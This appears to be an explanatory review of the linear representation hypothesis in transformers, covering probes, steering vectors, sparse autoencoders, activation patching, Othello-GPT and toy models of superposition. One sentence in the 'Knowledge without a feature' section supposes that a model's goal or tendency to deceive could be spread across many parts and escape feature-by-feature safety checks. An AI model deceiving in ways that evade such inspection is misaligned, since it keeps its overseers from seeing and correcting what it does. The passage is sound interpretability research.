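# Superposition, nonlinear features and the limits of the linear representation hypothesis in transformers

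## Activations, features and the linear picture

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks, and language models in particular, represent properties of the text they process as directions in the space of their internal values. A property such as "this sentence is in French" would have its own direction, and anyone who knew that direction could measure or change the property with simple arithmetic. The hypothesis is central to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out from a trained network's internals how it arrives at its output. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of that work assumes the hypothesis as a reason to use linear methods. But other researchers have found concepts that models appear to represent as circles or spirals,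 so how far to trust those methods is an open question.

### From tokens to a residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model splits text in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan et al., *PatchLens*, 2026). The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for each token. A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. A token's vector, as the layers update it, is called that token's residual stream.

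Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the arithmetic. Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and both work by addition:

x ← x + attention output

x ← x + feed-forward output

Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens' streams into later ones, never the reverse. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the stream at "of" has no information about the Colosseum until attention copies it there. The feed-forward layer, which many papers call a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's stream separately. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream, scales a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. After the last block, a final step turns the vector at "of" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model gets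 it right, "Rome" has the highest score.

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. These outputs share a limited number of dimensions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

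An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It can be pictured as a point in activation space, which has one axis for each entry in the vector. A direction in this space is an arrow from the origin whose length does not matter. If the arrow is given length one, its dot product with the activation measures how far the point lies along the direction. The dot product is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For the activation (2, −1, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one, it is 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. Moving the point at right angles to the direction does not change this value. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by scaling and adding a few fixed vectors. One nonzero vector gives a line through the origin, and two that do not lie on the same line give a plane.

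We look at directions in the residual stream rather than individual entries because the entries have no special status. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, even though the numbers in the entries would be different.

### Why a concept might be a direction

A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this word is a weekday". The term is surprisingly hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding network may have discovered that biologists have not. They tentatively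 chose the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

In a linear representation each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The linearity is confined to this one step. Whether a sentence is sarcastic is a complicated function of its words, and the network may need many layers to work it out. The hypothesis concerns only the form in which the answer then sits in the activation. (The next section takes up its exact versions.)

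Part of the idea's appeal comes from earlier work on word vectors. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple models to predict words from their neighbours and kept the vector that each word acquired. They found that arithmetic on these vectors could solve analogies. Subtracting "big" from "biggest" and adding "small" gives a vector whose nearest word is "smallest". In the most famous example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if the same offset separated male words from female ones. On a test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical analogies, their best-known model got 55% and 59% right, respectively, with near-synonyms counted as errors.

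The analogy result is weaker than its reputation. Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that their search excludes the question's own words from the possible answers. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) allowed those words as answers, and accuracy under the standard formula fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The most common answer became the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king." The offset added to that word apparently points in roughly the right direction but is too short to reach a different word. Results also vary with the test. Lee and colleagues cite one set of word vectors, GloVe, that scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

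Even so, some of the pattern is real. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives it mathematically from how often words occur together, assuming that each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes. It also notes that the pattern for a relation like king–queen survives when researchers delete every such word pair from the training text. But these embeddings give each word a single vector regardless of context, whereas a transformer's activations depend on context.

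For transformers there is a more direct argument, which comes from how the next layer gets its input. A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes, in its simplest form,

ReLU(w · x + b)

where w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The first thing the neuron does to the residual stream is take a dot product. If "weekday" has a direction, training can point w along it, and the neuron then responds to weekdays in one step. Had the model stored the same information as, say, the distance of the activation from the origin, no single dot product would pick it up and the model would need further computation to extract it. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes features stored as directions as "linearly accessible" for this reason.

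This efficiency argument makes directions a sensible default for information that many later neurons need, but it does not rule out alternatives. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a network can store information non-linearly and recover it over several layers. They describe their view that such schemes are generally inefficient as an intuition.

### Reading, writing and decomposing

If concepts are directions, three simple tools follow. The linear probe reads a concept out. To find out whether a model represents the birth years of famous people, a researcher feeds it thousands of names, records the activation a at the last token of each name, and looks for a weight vector w and a constant b such that

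f̂ = w · a + b

comes as close as possible to the true year f. The usual method, ordinary least squares, picks the w and b with the smallest total squared error. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with 8,000 prompts on Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model whose stream has 4,096 dimensions. For a yes-or-no property the recipe is much the same, with a cut-off or a probability at the end in place of a number.

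A steering vector writes. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the common recipe: collect one set of prompts that show the behaviour one wants and another set that show the behaviour one wants to suppress, average the activations of each set at some layer, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a vector v. While the model runs on new text, one then changes its activation by

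x ← x + αv

with α as a dial for the strength. Variants differ mainly in how much data goes into v and where it goes in. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one method that uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at a single token, and another that averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token the model generates. In each case the same vector goes in regardless of what the activation was beforehand. That makes sense if the concept is an additive direction, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) names the linear representation hypothesis as the basis of several such methods.

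For both tools the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the activations alone and tries to find the concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the works that brought the method to language models, and counted it as an advantage that it needs no labels. An SAE is a small separate network with two layers. Its encoder computes a strength for each of a very large number of candidate features:

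fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths, using one dictionary vector dᵢ per feature:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where c is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of all the fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖, which makes every active feature cost something. The cheapest solution then explains each activation with a few features and leaves the rest at exactly zero. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the dictionary vector, is there to close a loophole: without it, training could shrink the strengths and stretch the vectors to match, and so dodge the penalty. Each eᵢ does the job of a probe and each dᵢ could serve as a steering vector, except that a human must work out afterwards what the feature stands for.

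In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers artificially increased a feature's activation, the model's output shifted in line with that feature's apparent meaning. The decomposition was far from complete. The reconstructed activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. The training objective rewards close reconstruction from few features, and as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in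 NLP* (2026), this does not guarantee that those features match the model's underlying structure.

### Why a good probe is not enough

If a probe predicts birth years well, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the ways a probe can mislead: it may detect something that is only correlated with the property, later layers may not use what it detects, and a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise.

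The remedy is to change an internal value and see whether the output changes. Steering is one such intervention, and activation patching is a more controlled one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the model runs on "The Louvre is in" and its activations are saved. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in", with one chosen activation overwritten by the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The test is then repeated at other layers and positions. In a similar example from Lincroft and colleagues, overwriting a single activation at layer 20 with its counterpart from an Eiffel Tower prompt changed the model's answer for the Colosseum's city to Paris.

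The choice of prompts determines what the test detects. Swapping in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the language, not the landmark. The direction of the swap also matters. If a model needs two components to get an answer right, repairing one in a run where both are wrong doesn't fix the answer, so neither looks important. Breaking one in a run where both are right does make the answer fail. If either component is enough on its own, repairing one fixes the answer and breaking one has no effect. Repairing therefore tests whether a component is sufficient, while breaking tests whether it is necessary, and an experimenter who runs only one of these tests can miss components that matter.

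A probe can read a quantity accurately from a network's activations and still be poor at steering the network. Emneby and colleagues tested this in a setting where they could compute the right answer exactly. They used a small transformer that other researchers had trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, the network has to track how probable each hidden state is. A least-squares probe recovered these probabilities almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but shifting activations along the probe's directions to change the network's estimate hardly moved the output. The researchers then tried ridge regression, which penalises large probe weights, and chose the penalty that gave the best intervention results. This probe read the probabilities about forty times less accurately than the first, but steering with it left about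 a hundred times less error in the network's output.

The explanation lies in a short formula. Break activation space into its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary independently. The weight that least squares gives to a component is

covariance with the target ÷ variance along the component

If activations barely vary along some component, the divisor in the probe's weight for that component is close to zero, so even a very weak correlation with the target produces a very large weight. In the toy network, one such component, with a variance of around 10⁻¹⁸, accounted for more than 90% of the probe's squared weight, yet changing the activation along it barely affected the output. The ridge penalty adds a constant to the divisor, which shrinks the weights on these low-variance components.

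The same thing happened with birth years in Llama-2-7B. Swapping activations along the least-squares direction left the predicted decade as wrong as doing nothing, while swapping along the ridge direction roughly halved the error. This result is less clear-cut because the least-squares probe also did much worse on names it had not seen, so an ordinary check for overfitting would have revealed the problem. That check would not have helped in the toy network, where the least-squares probe stayed accurate on held-out data, ten times better than the ridge probe, but was still useless for steering.

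Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which a patch changed the model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the successful patch suggested the wrong mechanism. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component also depends on the state of the others. In GPT-2, a small early language model, this made some components look more important than they were and hid others entirely. A successful intervention is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, but it shows only that this kind of change can alter the output on these inputs.

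Probes, steering vectors and SAEs all treat a concept as a direction that can be handled more or less independently. Even without its dead features, the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues has nearly 12 million directions, far more than any residual stream has dimensions. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so a dot product with one will pick up traces of others. A direction also suits a quantity that can go up or down, but the days of the week form a cycle. This raises the questions of what happens to linear tools when features far outnumber dimensions, and when a concept is not shaped like a line.

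## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims, so whether a concept represented as a circle counts against the hypothesis depends on which claim is meant. Most researchers start from the wording in *Toy Models of Superposition*, that features correspond to directions in activation space. Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, later called this definition confusing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) because it conflates the idea that every feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

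### Adding and scaling

Olah now uses "linear" only for the mathematical behaviour, which he breaks into two conditions. Composition as addition means that a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger instance of a feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

Neither condition limits a feature to one direction. Imagine a model that stores colours on a colour wheel, in a plane, with hue as the angle and vividness as the distance from the centre. No single direction covers all the hues, but each hue has its own ray, and a fading colour slides along its ray towards the centre. The model can add a point on the wheel to the vectors of other features, which works well if those vectors are at right angles to the plane or nearly so. The wheel is therefore two-dimensional and linear. Now imagine that red sits at distance one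 from the origin and green at distance two in the same direction. A vivid red would then be the same point as a pale green, which breaks the scaling condition. (Something similar happens in certain recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, which store positions in concentric layers.)

Olah argues that interpretability could cope with losing one-dimensionality but not with losing linearity. The reason lies in how a neuron reads its input. If an activation is a sum of feature vectors, a dot product with the neuron's weights w splits into one term per feature:

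w · (x₁W₁ + x₂W₂) = x₁(w · W₁) + x₂(w · W₂)

If features combine by addition, a researcher can study what the weights do with each feature separately, whether the feature has a single direction or many directions arranged in a circle. In both cases, "red" still has a direction that can be detected or added, so existing results from probes and steering remain useful. If features didn't combine by addition, their contributions would no longer separate, and researchers would need a new approach to questions such as how to interpret weights.

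This is convincing for a single fixed value, but less so for computations that move around the color wheel. The vector from red to orange points in a different direction from the vector from green to turquoise, so no single steering vector can shift every color one step around the wheel.

Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but left open whether it belongs in the definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) treats this condition, linear accessibility, as a separate claim.

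### All features, or some

The 2022 wording also does not specify how many features it covers. Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with distinguishing a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way.

One counterexample refutes the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several, including circles for the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though its version also requires the directions to be universal and disentangled, so it is easier to refute. The circles refute the claim that every feature has a single direction, but they may not be counterexamples under Olah's definition, by which a circle is still linear if its points add and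 scale properly.

The weak version has plenty of support. The same work on steering vectors lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the features that researchers have both read and changed along a single vector. It also suggests that layer normalisation is another reason, besides efficiency, to expect features to be stored as directions. Layer normalisation repeatedly rescales a transformer's activations to a standard size, which disturbs information stored in a vector's length more than information stored in its direction.

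### Word pairs, probes and steering vectors

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, divide the hypothesis differently, by what a concept's vector is supposed to do. In the subspace version, the vector differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and every other such pair are parallel. In the measurement version, a linear probe can recover the probability of each value of the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

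Park and colleagues prove that these versions are closely connected, and the core of the argument is short. At its last step a language model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each word y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", take the logarithm, and the result is

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

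Suppose the subspace version holds, and the difference for each female–male pair is a positive multiple of one vector g. The log-odds are then a multiple of λ · g, so g is a linear probe for the gender of the next word. Adding a vector v to λ shifts the log-odds by a multiple of v · g. If v has a positive dot product with g, adding it favours "queen" over "king". If v also has a dot product of zero with the matching vector for English versus French, adding it does this without making French any more likely.

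The probe g and the steering vector v need not be the same vector. Suppose we rewrite two-dimensional activations by doubling their first entry. A steering vector (1, 1) must then become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same reading. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, even though software stores both as lists of the same length. Converting one into the other requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles. Park and colleagues use the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. In practice they compute v by multiplying g by the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors.

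"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the hypothesis on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between word pairs lined up far better than the differences between random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and adding a large enough multiple of it pushed "king" out of the top five.

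The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that they appear "practically everywhere", including where they shouldn't. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance can have the same effect. The alignment of word pairs is stronger evidence because Park and colleagues compared it with random pairs.

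A larger limitation is that the proofs cover only the last layer. They depend on the formula for the next word's probability, which applies just before the model scores its vocabulary. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address intermediate layers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which offers a theory of why linear structure arises, has the same limitation. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch an open problem.

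At first, the method also worked only for yes-or-no concepts with contrasting pairs of single tokens, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended it to features with no natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal.

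A stronger version holds that a linear subspace contains all the information about a concept, so deleting the subspace deletes the concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tested this with grammatical number, the difference between "walks" and "walk". Deleting the subspace removed most of the information about number, which is a good result for linear methods, but some information remained.

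### Black and white, mine and yours

Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, best shows how much depends on definitions. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to take a list of moves such as "A4" and continue it with a legal move. Its training included neither the rules nor a description of the board. They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did well and linear probes did badly, so the model appeared to store the board in a nonlinear form.

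*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network with different labels, classifying each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. The table gives the accuracy at the start of the residual stream and at the best layer.

| Probe | Start | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
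| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square gets 61.8%, and a linear probe on an untrained network gets no more than 37%.

The black-and-white probe does worse because a disc's colour is the product of two variables, and a linear probe can only take weighted sums. For one square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine, −1 if it is yours and 0 if the square is empty. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then m × t, which no weighted sum of m and t can equal. When both players' turns are equally common, a linear probe can do little better than chance at telling black discs from white ones, but it can still recognise empty squares. Averaged over a full game, about half the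 squares are empty, so a probe that got all of those right and guessed the colour of the rest would score roughly 75%, about what the black-and-white probe achieved.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the mine–yours directions causally affect the model's predictions. They added the vectors to the residual stream to flip the owner of a disc, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the vectors reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The average was 0.12 with the more elaborate editing method of Li and colleagues.

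Later work found similar results in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports much the same causal result in a model with four layers and one attention head per layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. This is better evidence that models learn the board than that they store it linearly.

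When a feature looks nonlinear, researchers may just have chosen the wrong feature. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model, and give the example of a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, while another could call it a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. But if researchers may redefine a feature whenever a linear probe fails, no failure can count against the hypothesis. The relabelling in Othello-GPT had further support, because researchers could also use the new directions to control the model's moves.

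### Could anything refute it?

Lee and colleagues make this complaint about the weak version in general. If someone finds a nonlinear feature, its defenders can reply that the feature was never among the "some" that the hypothesis covers. Success with one feature also doesn't carry over to others. We learn little about gender bias in sentences about nurses from a direction that turns "king" into "queen", although papers may call both features "gender". A result for one model may not hold for the next, and models go out of date quickly.

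They propose that any claim about linear representation should specify the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature, the dataset and the acceptable error. The claim should also state whether it concerns formation, meaning that a linear function can recover the feature, or use, meaning that the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

Othello-GPT is a good test of this proposal. For a middle layer of the model, a set of ordinary games and a tolerance of 5%, the claim that the model represents "black" and "white" linearly is false, while the claim that it represents "mine" and "yours" linearly is true. Both results could have been different. They also depend on the dataset. If it contained only positions with Black to move, "black" and "mine" would be the same label, so the black-and-white probe should succeed on the same model and layer.

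The diagnosis is less convincing than the remedy. Taken literally, the claim that some features are linear directions is already proven, because one good example is enough and Othello-GPT provides one. But the claim is too weak to support the way researchers use it. Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method. Justifying the method requires something like "the feature we study is probably linear", and a direction for Othello discs is little evidence that deception, for example, is linear.

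A claim about most features would be more useful. Researchers could in principle test it by choosing a large set of features in advance and counting how many are represented linearly. Park and colleagues' count of 26 out of 27 is a small example, although it covers only one model's word vectors. Breaking the hypothesis into thousands of local statements makes each one testable, but the results can guide work on a new feature only if someone adds them up.

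Theory gives only limited grounds for applying one model's results to another. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. Successive commercial models have different output distributions, so the theorem does not cover the case that worries Lee and colleagues.

Even a fully specified claim about formation can be too easy to satisfy. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed points from a square through a fixed set of random cosine functions and then through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe recovered the points' coordinates almost perfectly. With enough random functions of the input, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth target.

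The researchers therefore also predicted the activations from the coordinates. In a wide network trained with a penalty on large weights, the coordinates accounted for 99% of the variation in the activations, against about 20% in the untrained network. Six pretrained vision models fell between the two. This reverse test would be hard for a language model to pass, because any one feature accounts for only a small part of an activation. But it shows why a probe's accuracy needs to be compared with its accuracy on an untrained network, as Nanda and colleagues did.

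If researchers accept any readable encoding, not only linear ones, a common test of whether a network implements an algorithm can become uninformative. In this test, researchers match the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap values and check that the output changes as predicted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, the match was perfect for randomly initialised language models that could not do the task. Restricting the matching function to linear maps blocks this result. It can therefore be worth requiring linearity in such tests even where it is doubtful as a description of the model, as long as nobody takes a failed linear test to mean that the information is absent.

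### Knowledge without a feature

The discussion so far assumes that a model stores what it knows as features, but Smith doubts this. A chess program may search through many continuations before it chooses a move. In some sense it then knows that its move is better than the alternative, but it may have no variable that holds the reason, because the reason is spread over the entire search. Likewise, a network might use a jumble of circuits and rules of thumb to follow the rule for how a knight moves, with no vector that represents the rule. Smith argues that some knowledge must be like this, because a stored representation does nothing until some process acts on it. If that process always needed another stored representation, the explanation would never end.

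From about the middle of a game onwards, Othello-GPT often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the first one where probes can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a simpler method that works when few squares are empty. That method may combine features such as "empty" and "on the border", and editing the board directions still changes the predicted moves late in the game, so this is not a clear case of knowledge without features. It does show that a model can represent something linearly without that representation explaining all of the related behaviour.

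Smith's doubt matters most for plans to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. If a goal or a tendency to deceive exists only in the way many parts work together, it will not be on the list. The doubt is hard to test, though, because failing to find a feature may only mean that the search was poor. Smith accepts that many features have directions.

The table sets out the versions, with Smith's target as the last row.

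| Version | What would refute it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature is one-dimensional | A feature that no single direction captures | The shape of a feature's values in activation space, and interventions on that shape |
| Features add and scale (Olah) | A feature that changes meaning with the length of its vector, or that does not combine with others by addition | Interventions that rescale and combine feature vectors |
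| Strong: all features are linear directions | One solid counterexample | Searches for counterexamples; further successes cannot prove it |
| Weak: some features are linear directions | Only the collapse of every known example | A single example that passes both a probe and an intervention |
| Subspace (Park and colleagues) | Word pairs whose differences do not line up | Comparison with random word pairs |
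| Measurement (Park and colleagues) | No linear probe that predicts the concept on new data | Probes, with an untrained network as a baseline |
| Intervention (Park and colleagues) | No vector that changes the concept and leaves independent concepts alone | Steering, with checks for side effects |
| All information about a concept lies in a linear subspace | Information that survives deletion of the subspace | Deletion, followed by a search for what remains |
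| One feature in a fixed model, location and dataset (Lee and colleagues) | Error above the tolerance (formation), or no matching change in output (use) | Probes for formation, interventions for use |
| Features account for everything a model computes | A mechanism that does identifiable work but does not break down into features | Circuit analysis |

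## Superposition: storing more features than dimensions

An activation space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A model of that width can answer questions about far more than 4,096 people, places and subjects. If each has its own direction, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

The overlaps can be slight, because the number of directions that are all nearly perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a dot product with one feature's direction also includes part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This false signal is called interference. Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often interference occurs and whether the network can remove it.

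### The toy model

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, which makes it hard to check how the model stores them. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a small network for which they chose the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity is meant to resemble language, where most tokens have nothing to do with, say, Martin Luther King. The network squeezes the n numbers into a smaller number m and then tries to rebuild them:

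h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column Wᵢ for each feature, and h is a linear representation with these columns as its directions. The readout uses the same columns. For feature i it takes the dot product Wᵢ · h, adds a learned constant bᵢ (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero. Training chooses W and b to minimise the squared error

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over all inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts, since some features help with a task more than others. A network that sorts photographs of dogs by breed needs to know about floppy ears.

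Elhage and colleagues first gave the network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions first and the most important ones last.

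None of this happens without the ReLU. For a purely linear version, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Take two equally important features and one dimension. Dropping one feature costs 1. Storing both at full length in opposite directions brings the first term to zero, but the second is then 2. The best compromise is to shorten both vectors until their squared length is ½, and the total is then 1 again, no better than dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that the same holds in general: a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

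With a ReLU, when only feature i is active, with strength 1, the output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ). If the bias bⱼ is zero, this output is zero whenever the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ is negative. A negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap. Two features in opposite directions therefore interfere only when both are active.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze a network that stores two features in one dimension. Each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability p. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It makes a mistake only when both are on, so its expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an error of p, which is worse whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.05, the ReLU readout accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance, while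 the best linear readout accounts for 50% at any p. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network has stored almost intact.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension at many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. As either changed, the second feature switched abruptly between being absent, sharing the dimension and occupying it alone.

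### Five features in a plane

The pentagon is a numerical example of how superposition works and how it fails. Its five vectors, numbered 0 to 4, have length one and are spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. Neighbours have a dot product of 0.309, and vectors two steps apart have a dot product of −0.809. The table gives the readings for three inputs, before and after adding a bias of −0.309 and applying a ReLU.

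| Active features (strength 1) | Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dot product | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 0 | After bias and ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | Dot product | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 2 | After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | Dot product | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | After bias and ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

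When only feature 0 is active, the ReLU alone would leave false signals on its neighbours, 1 and 4. The bias removes them but also lowers the correct reading to 0.691. Lengthening the vectors to about 1.2 and setting the bias to −0.447 corrects this, so that feature 0 reads exactly 1 and the others read 0. Elhage and colleagues found that the vectors in their trained pentagons were off the unit circle for this reason. The correction is exact only for a feature at full strength. A feature at strength 0.5 would read 0.28, and one below about 0.31 would read 0.

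When features 0 and 2 are both active, each lowers the other's reading by 0.809, to 0.191, and the bias then removes both. Feature 1 is inactive but lies between them, and each adds 0.309 to its reading. The total of 0.618 stays positive after the bias, so the output shows feature 1 and neither of the active features.

No other readout could do better, because vectors 0 and 2 sum to exactly 0.618 times vector 1, which is the activation feature 1 produces alone at strength 0.618. Likewise, all five vectors sum to zero, the same activation as an empty input.

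The encoding is linear because the activation is always a sum of directions. Recovering the features cleanly requires a nonlinear step, which fails when too many features are active. In one of the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained, each feature is active 5% of the time, so about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature, and the network makes its worst errors on the roughly 2% that contain two or more.

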